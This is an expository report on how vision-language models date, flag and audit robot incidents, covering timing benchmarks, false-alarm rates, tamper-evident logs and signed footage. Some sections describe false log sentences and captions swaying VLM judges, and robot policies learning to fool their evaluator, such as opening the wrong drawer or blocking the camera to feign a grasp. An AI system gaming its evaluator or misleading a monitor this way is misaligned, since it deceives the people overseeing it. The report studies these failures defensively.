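A good model can date an event in a short clip to within about a second. That is enough to find the footage, but often too rough to tell which of two close events came first. Warning of danger in real time is much harder. On the available tests, most alarms come too early or too late, and the systems that researchers have timed take about three seconds or more to answer.

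### Why a second matters

Suppose a plate starts to slip from a robot's gripper at 12.0 seconds and hits the floor at 13.0. At 12.3 seconds, a person brushes against the robot's arm. If the log dates the slip from 12.5 to 14.0 seconds, the touch appears to come first, and a reader would probably blame the person even though the plate was already slipping.

Temporal IoU penalizes this error heavily because the slip is short. The same two errors, a start half a second late and an end one second late, hardly affect the score of a longer event:

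| Event | True span | Logged span | Overlap | Union | Temporal IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate slips | 12.0–13.0 s | 12.5–14.0 s | 0.5 s | 2.0 s | 0.25 |
| Robot wipes table | 12.0–22.0 s | 12.5–23.0 s | 9.5 s | 11.0 s | 0.86 |

But the wiping entry also starts half a second late, so it is no more reliable for working out the order of events. An auditor who cares about order should therefore measure the error in the start time directly, in seconds.

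For a live monitor, raising the alarm in time matters more than how closely the predicted interval overlaps the actual one. An alarm at 13.5 seconds is too late to save the plate, though it might keep a child away from the broken pieces.

### How a model produces a time

The most common method is to have the model write the time as text, using timestamps supplied with the frames. In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) thought current models were weak at locating events in time, so they printed the time on every frame in red, to a tenth of a second. They cut each video into two-second windows of 20 frames, starting every 1.5 seconds. For each window, the model had to answer "Safe" or give the time when the danger began. The prompt had to forbid times outside the window, because a model that can write any number may give a time that matches none of the frames it received.

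Taking the time from the frame's position in the video, as Mitrevski and colleagues do with their captions, avoids that problem. *VLESA* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a system that monitors people's activities through a first-person camera. One model predicts the person's goal and next action, and a second, smaller model assesses whether that action would be safe. The system checks frames half a second apart, so it can't date a danger more precisely than to the nearest half second.

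Another option is to score the robot's progress at each moment and look for where the score drops. This can show when an attempt began to go wrong, even if nobody has described the failure.

Whichever method a designer chooses, the log also needs sensible boundaries between events, which about 13% of the descriptions in CaptionBench got wrong.

### How faulty labels distorted older scores

In most tests of event localization, the model gets a video and a description, such as "a person drinks from a cup", and must find when the event happens. Its answer usually counts as correct if the temporal IoU with a human label is at least 0.5. This scoring is reliable only if the human labels are right, and in the most popular tests they were often wrong.

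*TimeLens* (2025) re-checked three widely used sets of labels. In Charades-STA, which shows everyday indoor activities, 20.6% of the descriptions did not pick out a single moment, and 34.9% of the labels had inaccurate times. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) reports that about 66% of the labels in Charades-STA and 70% of those in ActivityNet Captions were rewritten. The corrected Charades-STA has 3,363 labels on videos averaging 29 seconds, and the corrected ActivityNet Captions has 4,500 on videos averaging 135 seconds.

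Correcting the labels changed the ranking of models. *TimeLens* reports that the old labels gave open models scores that were too high and commercial models scores that were too low. With the corrected labels, the commercial models were far ahead.

One reason is that models can learn patterns in a test's labels. *Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (2026) compared the old and corrected labels for 870 Charades-STA questions whose wording had not changed. It took the time spans predicted by TimeLens-8B, a model trained on more carefully made labels, and made each one eight seconds long while keeping its midpoint. This raised the share of answers counted as correct under the old labels from 42% to 68%, although the model had not located the events any more accurately.

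*Towards Agentic Video Corpus Moment Retrieval* (2026) found much the same by adding a fixed margin to a model's predicted spans:

| Test | Labels | Correct without margin | Correct with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charades-STA | Old | 26.4% | 74.5% |
| Charades-STA | Corrected | 41.7% | 41.6% |
| ActivityNet Captions | Old | 36.4% | 41.6% |
| ActivityNet Captions | Corrected | 52.7% | 51.4% |

In one case, the model picked the wrong scene, but the margin raised the IoU from 0.07 to 0.54, enough to count as correct. Even the spans that independent human annotators marked agreed best with the old Charades labels when widened by two seconds.

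A model that does this would be a poor choice for an audit. Even if perfectly centred, an eight-second entry for the broken glass would run from 37.6 to 45.6 seconds. It would start 3.6 seconds before the forearm touched the glass and have an IoU of only 0.1. Anyone choosing a model should therefore ignore scores based on the old labels, including recent high ones.

The scores on corrected labels look worse but are more useful. The model in the table failed to reach an IoU of 0.5 on about half of the descriptions, even though it was given the right video and told what to look for. It probably scored higher on ActivityNet because the events there are longer, so the same error in seconds lowers IoU less. Other models may do better, since commercial models lead on corrected labels. But these videos show people, often in events lasting many seconds, so the scores are weak evidence of how accurately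 a model would date a 0.3-second collision.

*Accuracy Is Not Evidence* tested whether a model's answers depended on the footage of the event. It examined the questions that the model answered correctly only after training that rewarded overlap. Hiding the frames that showed the event left only 24% of these answers correct, while hiding the same number of other frames left 88% correct. Most of the answers therefore depended on seeing the event. The model could presumably guess the others from the rest of the video, and in a log those guesses would look as precise as the other entries.

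### When did an attempt start to go wrong?

Few tests ask this about robots. REFLECT's best timestamps came from a simulator with perfect object detection, and RoboGaze's benchmark covers only AI-generated videos.

The progress estimates of Ji and colleagues offer another way to look for the moment. Their judge model gives each point in the video a score from 0, for no progress, to 1, for a finished task. To measure lost progress, they compare the current score with the best one so far and average the difference over the attempt:

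- Lost progress = average of (best score so far − current score)

Suppose a robot carrying a plate scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 at five successive moments. Its shortfalls from the highest score so far are 0, 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.1, so the average is 0.08. An auditor would care more about the fall from 0.6 to 0.3, because it shows where in the recording to look. A separate measure, the share of time in which the score hardly changes, distinguishes a robot that is stuck from one that keeps undoing its own work.

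Ji and colleagues tried this on five policies in a simulator. On a task of putting bread in a basket, OpenVLA-OFT got at least three-quarters of the way in 84% of its 50 attempts but finished only 2%. Its score was on average 26 points out of 100 below its earlier best. The average gap was about 16 points for another policy, ACT, which spent more of its time making no progress.

These results are only as good as the judge, so the researchers built RoboPulse, a test with 1,800 pairs of moments from 816 tasks. Each pair comes from a single attempt, and the model has to decide whether the later moment in the pair represents progress or a setback. Guessing would score 0.50. The pairs differ in how much of the task separates the two moments:

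| Model | Small step | Medium step | Large step | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine (progress model) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GVL (progress model) | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| VLAC (progress model) | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The general models performed close to chance on small steps, the ones that matter for finding the first sign of trouble. A general model could perhaps detect that a plate has gone from the sink back to the table, but not that it has begun to slide in the gripper.

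Robo-Dopamine's lead calls for some caution because RoboPulse may favor that model. The benchmark measures step size with a method from the paper that introduced Robo-Dopamine, and the two papers share an author. The model was also much weaker on real robots. Ji and colleagues write that it scored above 0.75 on small steps in every setting, but their results show 0.66 on real robots steered by people, compared with 0.89 in simulation.

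RoboPulse also leaves out the hardest moments. It includes only stretches in which progress moved steadily in one direction, and excludes those where progress wavered or annotators were unsure. Failures often begin in such stretches, so a good score shows that a model can recognize the direction of change, but not how precisely it can date the turning point.

### Using a model's times in an audit

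*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct evidence of how accurately, in seconds, models date events. It introduced a set of safety tests called ASIMOV-2.0. The video part has 287 AI-generated clips, each five to ten seconds long, based on hospital injury reports. The model has to name the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have intervened to prevent the injury. It receives the whole clip before it answers, so the task resembles auditing more than live monitoring.

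Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second in 56% of the clips. GPT-5 came that close in only about 8%, according to Hu and colleagues. Both models are old, and newer ones may be better, but the gap shows that an auditor can't assume every leading model dates events accurately.

The test conditions were also favourable. Five people marked the time of the event in each clip, and the researchers kept only clips where the standard deviation of those times was below one second. In an eight-hour recording, a model would have to find the event before dating it.

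An average error of 0.75 seconds is small enough for a reviewer to find an event quickly, but how reliably it establishes the order of two events depends on the gap between them. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, events one second apart would appear in the wrong order about 23% of the time, and events three seconds apart about 1% of the time. Errors within one window may well shift both events in the same direction, in which case the order would be wrong less often.

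An auditor can therefore use the model's times as pointers to the footage. When two events are less than about three seconds apart, a person should step through the original frames and record the first frame of contact. At 30 frames a second, that fixes the time to within about 0.03 seconds if the recording's frame rate is correct. The reviewer should start a few seconds before the logged time, because the cause of an accident usually appears earlier. A log with errors of a second or two can still support a reliable audit if someone makes this check, but nobody should use an unchecked log to decide who was to blame.

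### Too early, too late or not at all

A live monitor has no second look, so the error matters as soon as it happens. HomeSafe-Bench, released in March 2026, is the closest test to a home robot. It contains 438 clips of robots doing something dangerous, such as driving into a chair or putting a sealed container in a microwave. Annotators marked four moments in each clip:

- intent onset, when the movement first visibly heads towards danger
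- the intervention deadline, 0.2 seconds before the point of no return
- the point of no return, after which harm is very likely
- impact, when the harm happens.

A useful alarm comes between intent onset and the deadline. These are the shares of clips in which the first two commercial models, several open models and the researchers' own system, HD-Guard, raised the alarm in each phase:

| Model | Before intent was visible | In time | After the deadline, before impact | Never, or after impact |
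|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 14% | 19% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 15% | 9% | 10% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54% | 22% | 15% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47% | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 11% | 7% | 26% | 55% |
| HD-Guard | 25% | 15% | 28% | 32% |

Of the models tested, InternVL3.5-8B raised the alarm on time most often, but it did so in only 22% of the clips and was too early in more than half. Qwen3-VL-4B raised far fewer early alarms but missed most of the hazards.

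The test's design probably adds to the early alarms. Each clip has several windows, and the model can wrongly flag any of them. A model that wrongly flags one harmless window in ten has a 34% chance of raising a false alarm within the first four. The prompt also includes instructions to give a timely warning and to focus on the very beginning of the risky behaviour.

The labels are uncertain too. In a comparison of about 235 clips, two annotators differed by an average of 1.1 seconds on intent onset, 0.8 seconds on the point of no return and 1.9 seconds on impact. Impact ought to be the easiest to mark, but in some clips the accident never happens on screen, and annotators are then supposed to mark the last frame. Pu and colleagues had 238 clips with conflicting labels annotated again, which should have removed the worst errors. Still, some alarms that count as slightly early may have been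 reasonable.

The bigger limitation is that every clip contains a hazard, so InternVL3.5-8B's detection rate of 97% could mean it nearly always raises an alarm. The clips also come from a simulator or a video generator, and people removed those that broke the laws of physics. Real homes have worse lighting and far more uneventful footage.

### Alarms in harmless scenes

*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 481 clips with a developing danger and 259 without one. The clips cover driving, home life, health care and industry, and few if any involve robots. The driving and home clips are real, while the others are AI-generated. Each model received three seconds of video at a time, could not see what came next, and had to give a warning and name the source of the danger.

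Gemini 3.1 Pro warned of something before the accident in 93.6% of the dangerous clips, but its first warning came after the danger was visible and at least a second before the accident in only 30.8% of them. In 20.0%, the first warning met both timing conditions and named the right source, and no other model did better. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 14.3% on the same measure and raised false alarms in 46.7% of the harmless clips.

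Models that caught more dangers also raised more false alarms (correlation 0.64). Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models react to activity instead of predicting whether it will lead to harm. Claude Opus 4.7's results in two settings support this. In home footage, it gave a well-timed first warning in 56% of the dangerous clips and raised false alarms in 23% of the harmless ones. In driving footage, where ordinary traffic looks much like the seconds before a crash, the figures were 6% and 82%. Footage of a robot working close to people may be more like the driving footage, because nearly every safe handover resembles the start of a collision.

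Even when the models gave a warning at the right time, they correctly identified the source of the danger in only 57% of cases on average. They might pick the wrong car, or warn about a pedestrian when the danger came from a vehicle. A company that kept these warnings in its audit log would need to check the source as carefully as the time.

*EgoSafetyBench* (2026) has 1,200 scenarios from a robot's point of view, with a label for every half second. Some scenes are routine, some look suspicious but are safe, and others contain hazards that depend on context. Many scenarios have a near-identical partner that differs in one visible detail, so a model can't do well just by recognizing the type of scene. The ten models tested were good at recognizing that a video contained a hazard but often missed the hazardous moments within it. Some models that appeared safe were raising alarms indiscriminately.

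Training can improve the timing, although the evidence is hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues trained their safety filter on first-person images paired with safe and unsafe actions, then tested the whole system on 189 ASIMOV-2.0 clips. It intervened at the exact moment the human raters chose in 43% of clips and within half a second of it in 72%, compared with 19% and 40% for a version with an untrained filter. Hu and colleagues state that ASIMOV-2.0 has only unsafe videos, but Jindal and colleagues list 193 of its 287 clips as having no realistic injury. If Jindal and colleagues are right, at least 95 of the 189 clips had no injury to prevent, and intervening in those clips may have been a false alarm.

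A separate test on single images gives a better idea of how common false alarms are. The trained filter recognized 89% of unsafe actions and wrongly rejected about 10% of safe ones. If that rate held in continuous use, a filter that checked twice a second would raise about 700 false alarms in an hour of harmless work. Many would be repeats, but there would still be too many for the monitor to be practical.

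Models can also report too little. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a different test despite the similar name, had models explore a simulated home and report standing hazards, such as a knife within a child's reach. The best model found only 30% of them and had an F1 of 34.7 out of 100, while a person scored 98.0 on a sample of the tasks. The test doesn't measure timing. The models explored too little of the home and recognized too few of the hazards in view. A monitor that is oversensitive to movement could therefore still miss a stationary hazard.

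### The three-second delay

Pu and colleagues designed HD-Guard to respond faster than a large model could alone. A small model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, checks the video continuously and labels each frame green, yellow or red. Green means safe, and the system samples one frame a second. Red means immediate danger and stops the robot. Yellow raises the rate to five frames a second and sends the last few frames to a larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B, which reasons about what the robot is holding, where it is moving and what could go wrong. Meanwhile, the small model keeps checking the video and can still stop the robot.

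The system's average delay was 3.10 seconds, almost the same as the small model's 3.07 and about half the 6.25 seconds of another large model. Its safety score was 25 out of 100, compared with 18 for the small model alone. An alarm earns full marks if it comes between intent onset and the deadline, and fewer if it comes late. Adding the larger model therefore improved the verdicts with almost no extra delay, but three seconds is still too slow for most collisions.

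In one of Pu and colleagues' examples, a robot drives towards a chair. Its intent becomes visible at 3.3 seconds, the deadline for an alert is 4.2 seconds, and the robot hits the chair at 5.1 seconds. HD-Guard gives a red alert at 2.1 seconds, which the researchers present as a success. By the rules of their test, however, that alert is too early, because nothing in the robot's movement yet pointed to a collision. And if 2.1 seconds is the time of the frame, a delay of 3.1 seconds would bring the alert at 5.2 seconds, just after the impact. To meet the deadline, the system would have had to react to a frame from 1.1 seconds, more than two seconds before the intent became visible.

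Pu and colleagues argue that HD-Guard's tendency to react early, by 2.39 seconds on average, compensates for the delay. On those figures, the average alert would still arrive about 0.7 seconds late. More importantly, a model that reacts early because it is oversensitive will also raise alarms when there is no danger, and a test without harmless clips can't count those false alarms.

Like HD-Guard, commercial models respond with a delay. In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues measured how long they took to judge each three-second window. The fastest, GPT-5.4 mini, took a median of 3.5 seconds. First warnings that came after the danger appeared and before the accident preceded the accident by a median of only 1.7 seconds. That figure excludes computing time, so in practice a typical correct warning would have arrived almost two seconds after the accident.

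Continuous monitoring was also expensive. Claude Opus 4.7 would cost up to an estimated $12,000 per camera per day if it processed one window every three seconds, and ten times as much at the test's own pace of one every 0.3 seconds. Prices and speeds change quickly, and a company could use a smaller model, but Jindal and colleagues found that smaller and faster models generally did worse on their safety tests.

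Raising the frame rate does little to solve these problems. HD-Guard's safety score was 23.5 when it used one frame a second after a yellow or red label, 25.0 at five frames and 24.9 at ten. Pu and colleagues recommend five, which is sensible, but a 0.1-point difference between five and ten on 438 clips is far too small to show which rate is best. The higher rate is worth the extra computing for an audit, because a 0.3-second contact can fall between frames and the results aren't needed immediately.

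### Where live monitoring could work

Current evidence doesn't support using a VLM as the only safeguard that can stop a moving robot. An arm travelling at half a metre a second covers about 1.5 metres in 3.1 seconds, which is further than many arms can reach. Stopping it in time requires a system that reacts in a small fraction of a second, such as a contact sensor or a barrier that cuts the power.

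Slowing the robot helps because the arm moves less during the same delay. At 10 centimetres per second, it would move 31 centimetres before the verdict arrived. That might be acceptable for a robot lifting a pan near an adult, but not for one working 10 centimetres from a child's face.

A VLM is better suited to dangers that develop slowly. In another HomeSafe-Bench example, a robot puts a sealed plastic container in a microwave. GPT-5.1 praised the robot's gentle movements and reported no danger. HD-Guard detected the risk of an explosion but stopped the robot at 5.8 seconds, almost two seconds after the marked point of no return. Pu and colleagues point out that heating takes time, so someone could probably still have prevented the accident.

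Asking for the verdict before the robot acts would be safer. A robot that is about to close the microwave door can wait three seconds for an answer, and a false alarm then causes a short pause and perhaps a question to the owner. This works only for risks visible in advance, so it wouldn't have saved the glass, which the robot had no plan to touch.

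## Can misleading text or deliberate interference corrupt the log?

Suppose a robot's gripper closes around a plate and its controller records "plate grasped", but the plate then slips out and falls. A VLM that receives the controller's message along with the video may log a successful grasp, even though the frames show the plate on the floor. This can happen without any dishonesty, because a controller can record success based on the robot's movements without checking where the object went.

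### How one false sentence changes a verdict

Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, measured this effect on 240 short stretches of robot video. The robot was getting closer to its goal in half of them and losing progress in the other half. Three VLMs classified each stretch using the instruction and up to 12 frames. In some runs they also received one invented log sentence stating that the robot was advancing the task.

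Any extra text might change an answer, so the researchers compared the false sentence with a neutral one of similar length about how the camera recorded the frames.

They also had to make sure the models were judging the movement. Of the 120 stretches with progress, 97 came from the start of an attempt, compared with 3 of the 120 with setbacks, so a model could often guess correctly from the opening scene. The researchers therefore also showed each stretch backwards, which makes a setback look like progress. They counted a setback as detected only if the model labeled it a setback in the normal order and progress in reverse.

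| Model | Setbacks judged correctly both ways | Changed to "progress" by the false line | Changed by the neutral line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 | 9.5 points |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 | 18.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 | 35.2 points |

On the 56 setbacks that all three models had judged correctly both ways, the difference shrank to about 2 points for Gemini but was still 16 for Qwen and 21 for GPT. False lines describing setbacks had an even larger effect on how the models judged footage of real progress, at 13 to 56 points. A mistaken fault message could therefore lead a model to judge a normal movement as a failure.

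A more specific false claim, that the task was complete, made Qwen change its verdict 36 percentage points more often than unrelated log lines did, averaged over eight wordings of the claim. It had no detectable effect on Gemini.

*Don't Read the Log* (Xu, 2026) had earlier found a similar weakness in models that check AI-generated videos. It used 59 clips in which a requested event was visibly missing, such as a woman who held a mug but never drank. When given a log that reported success, three open Qwen models accepted 78% to 90% of these clips, up from 7% to 19% without any text. GPT-5.4 mini's acceptance rate rose only from 12% to 14%. But another commercial model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was the most easily swayed of the three models in the robot test, possibly in part because it ran with little reasoning and low image detail. A company should therefore test the exact model and settings it plans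 to use.

### A warning and its price

The simplest remedy that Zhao and Yang tried was a sentence telling the model that the log might be inaccurate and that it should judge from the frames. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this cut the number of overturned verdicts from 32 to 1. For the other two models, they also measured how much a true log helped:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy on setbacks with a false log | Gain from a true log |
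|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no warning | 73% | +11.7 points |
| Gemini, warning | 91% | −1.7 points |
| Qwen, no warning | 58% | +18.6 points |
| Qwen, warning | 81% | +12.5 points |

With the warning, Gemini no longer benefited from a true log, and Qwen benefited less. That loss is probably acceptable in an audit. The invented logs stated only whether the robot was making progress, so a model could benefit from a true one just by copying it, and an auditor can read the robot's account separately.

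A warning doesn't always work this well. Xu told the Qwen models to ignore logs and use only the frames, but they still accepted 41% to 63% of the failed clips when the log reported success.

### Rewording the instruction

Even accurate text can change a verdict. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 rewordings of their instructions. Three language models checked each rewording, and the researchers discarded it if any of them found a change in meaning. VLMs then scored the robot's progress from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of recordings that received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) under different wordings of the same instruction:

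| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Goal described instead of action, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 33% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3% | 10% | 11% |

These figures are high partly because each recording had at least five wordings, and a single contradiction was enough for the recording to count. A single rewording changed Gemini 3 Flash's verdict only 10% to 14% of the time. A consistent model can also be inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most consistent general model, but its average score was about one point away from the human score.

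Averaging the scores from several wordings made the models more consistent and more accurate, but required more model calls. Jeung and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model with a penalty for inconsistent scores, which cut contradictions in the hardest group from 20% to 6%. The penalty may account for only a small part of that improvement, because the training also taught the model the correct scores. RoboReward-4B, which was trained on scored robot videos without the penalty, reached 9%.

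An auditor could ask the model about each important event in several wordings and send any contradictory answers to a person. Using one fixed wording would make the log look more consistent without making it more accurate.

### Training a robot on a judge's score

Some people and companies will have a motive to corrupt a log, such as a worker who caused an accident or a company facing a lawsuit. Carefully crafted input can mislead video models, as it can other neural networks. A robot can also learn behaviour that misleads a model without anyone intending it, if the robot's developers use that model's scores as the training reward.

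In this kind of training, a policy makes many attempts, a model scores each one, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The policy learns only from the score, so if the model scores a failure as a success, the policy gets the same reward as for a real success. Models can make this mistake even when the failure is obvious. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that failed to grasp a drawer's handle and left the drawer closed, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robot work, scored the attempt 5 out of 5.

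*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, using scores from a model called Robometer as the reward. After training, the robot opened both the correct drawer and the wrong one more often. When the reward came instead from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, successes rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by less than 2, which is within the margin of error.

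A formula explains why. If training rewards a high score but penalizes large departures from the policy's original behaviour, the best possible policy satisfies:

- New share of an outcome = old share × e^(score / β) ÷ average of e^(score / β) over all attempts

β is the strength of the penalty. An outcome whose attempts all score above the average becomes more common when the penalty is strong, whether or not the score is deserved. The calculated column below sets β to 0.5 and gives every attempt its group's average score:

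| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Calculated share after | Measured share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

A different β would change the sizes, but the direction is clear. Robometer scores opening the wrong drawer almost as high as opening the correct one, and far higher than fumbling at the handle, so both outcomes replace fumbling.

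The usual checks would miss this, because the success rate went up and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the comparison was limited to wrong-drawer failures, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The effect also carried over to a real robot arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials before training and 24% after.

Luo and colleagues recommend scoring the untrained policy's attempts first and checking whether any kind of failure scores above the attempts it could replace. This check correctly predicted the result in all nine of their studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. They also found a way to stop a robot from getting credit for mistakes such as opening the wrong drawer during simulated training. Before scoring, they put every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original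 place and render the images again.

Training can fail more badly than this. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on a VLM's verdicts. Its reward rose, but it never completed the task.

An auditor should find out which model scored the policy during training and use a different one for the audit, because the policy may have learned to fail in ways that the training model can't recognize. A different model may still miss some of the same failures. Training on RoboReward-8B's scores increased wrong-drawer failures about as much as training on Robometer's did.

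### Withholding the robot's own account

The most reliable protection against misleading text is to leave it out of the model's input. Xu proposes giving a model only the evidence that can answer the question. The model would get the frames when asked what happened in the scene, and the software's log when asked which commands the software issued.

In a simulation with 36 failed clips, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters accepted 8% of the clips when it received only the frames, 25% when it also received an ordinary log, and 69% when that log included the verdict of a smaller, weaker model. A second model that checks a video log should therefore give its own verdict before it receives the first model's.

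A smaller Qwen model answered four kinds of questions about the software's actions with 89% to 100% accuracy from the log alone, and 93% to 100% when it also had the frames.

Text can also reach the model inside the images. False captions made the smaller model accept 50% of the failed clips, and blurring all detected text reduced this to 14%, the same rate as without captions. Blurring would also remove timestamps on the frames, so a program should add those afterwards. It could hide evidence, such as the warning label on a bottle, so a person may need to review the unblurred frames.

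### Cameras that the robot does not control

A robot's own camera usually sends its images through the robot's computer, where a fault could stop or alter the recording when an investigator most needs it. A wall camera with its own power, clock and storage avoids this problem, as long as the robot's software can't change its settings or delete its files.

A single independent camera can still give a false impression. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot, trained on human ratings, that learned to put its gripper between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. A second camera at a different angle would probably have exposed this.

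Missing footage is fairly easy to detect. A camera that records 30 frames a second should produce 1,800 a minute. If only 1,776 arrive, 0.8 seconds are missing, which is long enough to hide the whole glass accident.

Frozen images are harder to detect because the frames keep arriving on time. A VLM would probably report that the robot stood still. Images from a working camera nearly always differ slightly, even in a still room, so a program can look for identical frames. Compression can erase these small differences, so the check works best inside the camera. Keeping a running clock in view is a cheap alternative. The log should mark any frozen or missing stretch as "no valid footage" rather than uneventful.

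### A hash chain with three entries

Independent footage doesn't stop someone from editing the text of the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable, because changing even one letter of an entry produces a completely different hash, or fingerprint. Each hash covers an entry's text and the hash of the entry before it:

- Hash of entry *n* = hash(text of entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones:

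| Entry | Text | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.4 s: arm reaches for plate | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 41.2 s: forearm strikes glass | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 43.0 s: hand grasps plate | b940 | 2fd8 |

1. The program combines the first entry with a fixed starting code, 0000, and computes 7c1e.
2. It combines the second entry with 7c1e and computes b940.
3. It combines the third entry with b940 and computes 2fd8, which now depends on all three entries.

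Suppose someone later changes "forearm" to "child's elbow" in the second entry. Its hash becomes e35a, but the third entry still contains b940, so the two no longer match. The forger could hide the mismatch by recomputing the third hash as well, but the chain would then end in a different code, such as 91c6. Anyone who had kept the original final code, 2fd8, could tell that the log had changed.

Someone outside the company therefore has to hold the latest hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that an operator can't be trusted to vouch for its own log when it is a party to the dispute. The robot's owner, an insurer or a time-stamping service could receive the hash. If the company sends the hash once an hour, it could still rewrite up to an hour of entries unnoticed. Crosby and Wallach propose in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that outside auditors also challenge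 the log's keeper to prove that old entries are still present and unchanged.

A similar limit applies if an attacker takes over the computer that writes the log. The method in Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) protects the entries written before the takeover, but the attacker can write false ones afterwards.

The chain proves that nobody has altered the entries since the outsider received the hash, but not that the entries are true or complete. If the VLM had wrongly named the child's elbow as the cause from the start, the chain would have preserved that error. A reviewer who finds such an error should add a correction as a new entry and leave the old one in place.

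### Signed footage and retained originals

Cameras can protect video in much the same way. The *Media Signing Specification* (2026) from ONVIF, an industry group that sets standards for security cameras, has the camera compute hashes of the compressed video and sign them in batches with a secret key. Each batch also contains a hash from the previous one, which fixes the order of the batches. Anyone with suitable software can then check whether the footage is authentic, authentic with missing parts, not signed, or not authentic.

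An auditor needs to know some of the standard's limits:

- Anyone can strip out the signatures, which changes the result to "not signed". Unsigned footage from a camera that normally signs its video is therefore suspicious.
- The last moments of an exported clip may have no signature, so the clip should continue well past the accident.
- The standard doesn't cover sound, so the noise of breaking glass would need separate protection.

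The protection also begins only when the video leaves the camera. If the sensor froze, the camera would sign the frozen images and the software would mark them as authentic. C2PA, a standard for recording where media came from, has the same limit. Its explainer states that C2PA credentials show whether the information about a file's origin is well-formed and free from tampering, not whether it is true.

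Media signing is still new. ONVIF expects to release the final version at the end of 2026, according to its *Media Signing Add-on* FAQ. The camera maker Axis describes its own version, which ties each signature to the camera's unique ID.

ONVIF also explains that people can copy and share a signed clip and still verify it, as long as the signed video data is unchanged and the clip includes the information needed for verification. Recompressing the video, cropping it or blurring faces would invalidate the signature. An operator that blurs faces for privacy should give reviewers the blurred copy and keep the signed original under restricted access for as long as auditors may need it.

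The operator should also save the exact text that the VLM received with the frames. If that text included "plate grasped", a reviewer could rerun the model without that phrase and see whether the entry changes.

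## How can the log be checked with other sensors, second models and people?

Each kind of check catches different errors, so a reliable audit needs several. A second model is good at removing hallucinated events, while force and sound sensors can show whether contact happened. Missed events are the hardest errors to find. Someone has to estimate their number by watching footage where the log records no events, or by planting events and counting how many are missing from the log.

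| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Force, sound and joint data | False or missing contacts, wrong times | Wrong person or object |
| Monitor inside the policy | Missed failures, when the policy was unsure | Damage done while the policy ran normally |
| Second model | Hallucinated events, wrong details | Errors that both models make |
| Person checks the entries | Hallucinated events, wrong actor, wrong order | Missed events |
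| Person watches a random sample of unflagged footage | Missed events, as an estimated total | Most individual missed events |
| Planted events | The miss rate for the kinds of event planted | Kinds of event that nobody planted |

### Force, sound and joint data

Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MAIA*, measured how much force data adds to video. They recorded 2,852 attempts at 18 tasks that depend on contact, such as inserting a plug or wiping a bowl, using one robot arm, three cameras and a force sensor at the wrist. Their model predicts whether the interaction will go wrong within the next 50 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. These are its balanced accuracies on familiar tasks:

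| Type of task | Video only | Video and planned actions | Video, planned actions and force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Wiping | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Pressing | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Following a fixed path | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Doors, drawers and similar objects | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Adding the planned actions alone didn't help on average, presumably because a plan describes what the robot should do, not what happened. Also adding force readings helped most with wiping, where the hand can seem to move normally after it has lost contact with the surface. On tasks left out of the main training, the average rose less, from 0.67 with video only to 0.71 with all three. The annotators also used the force readings when they labelled the attempts, which may favour the model that receives them. But judging contact afterwards should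 be easier than predicting it, so an auditor might gain more from force data than these figures suggest.

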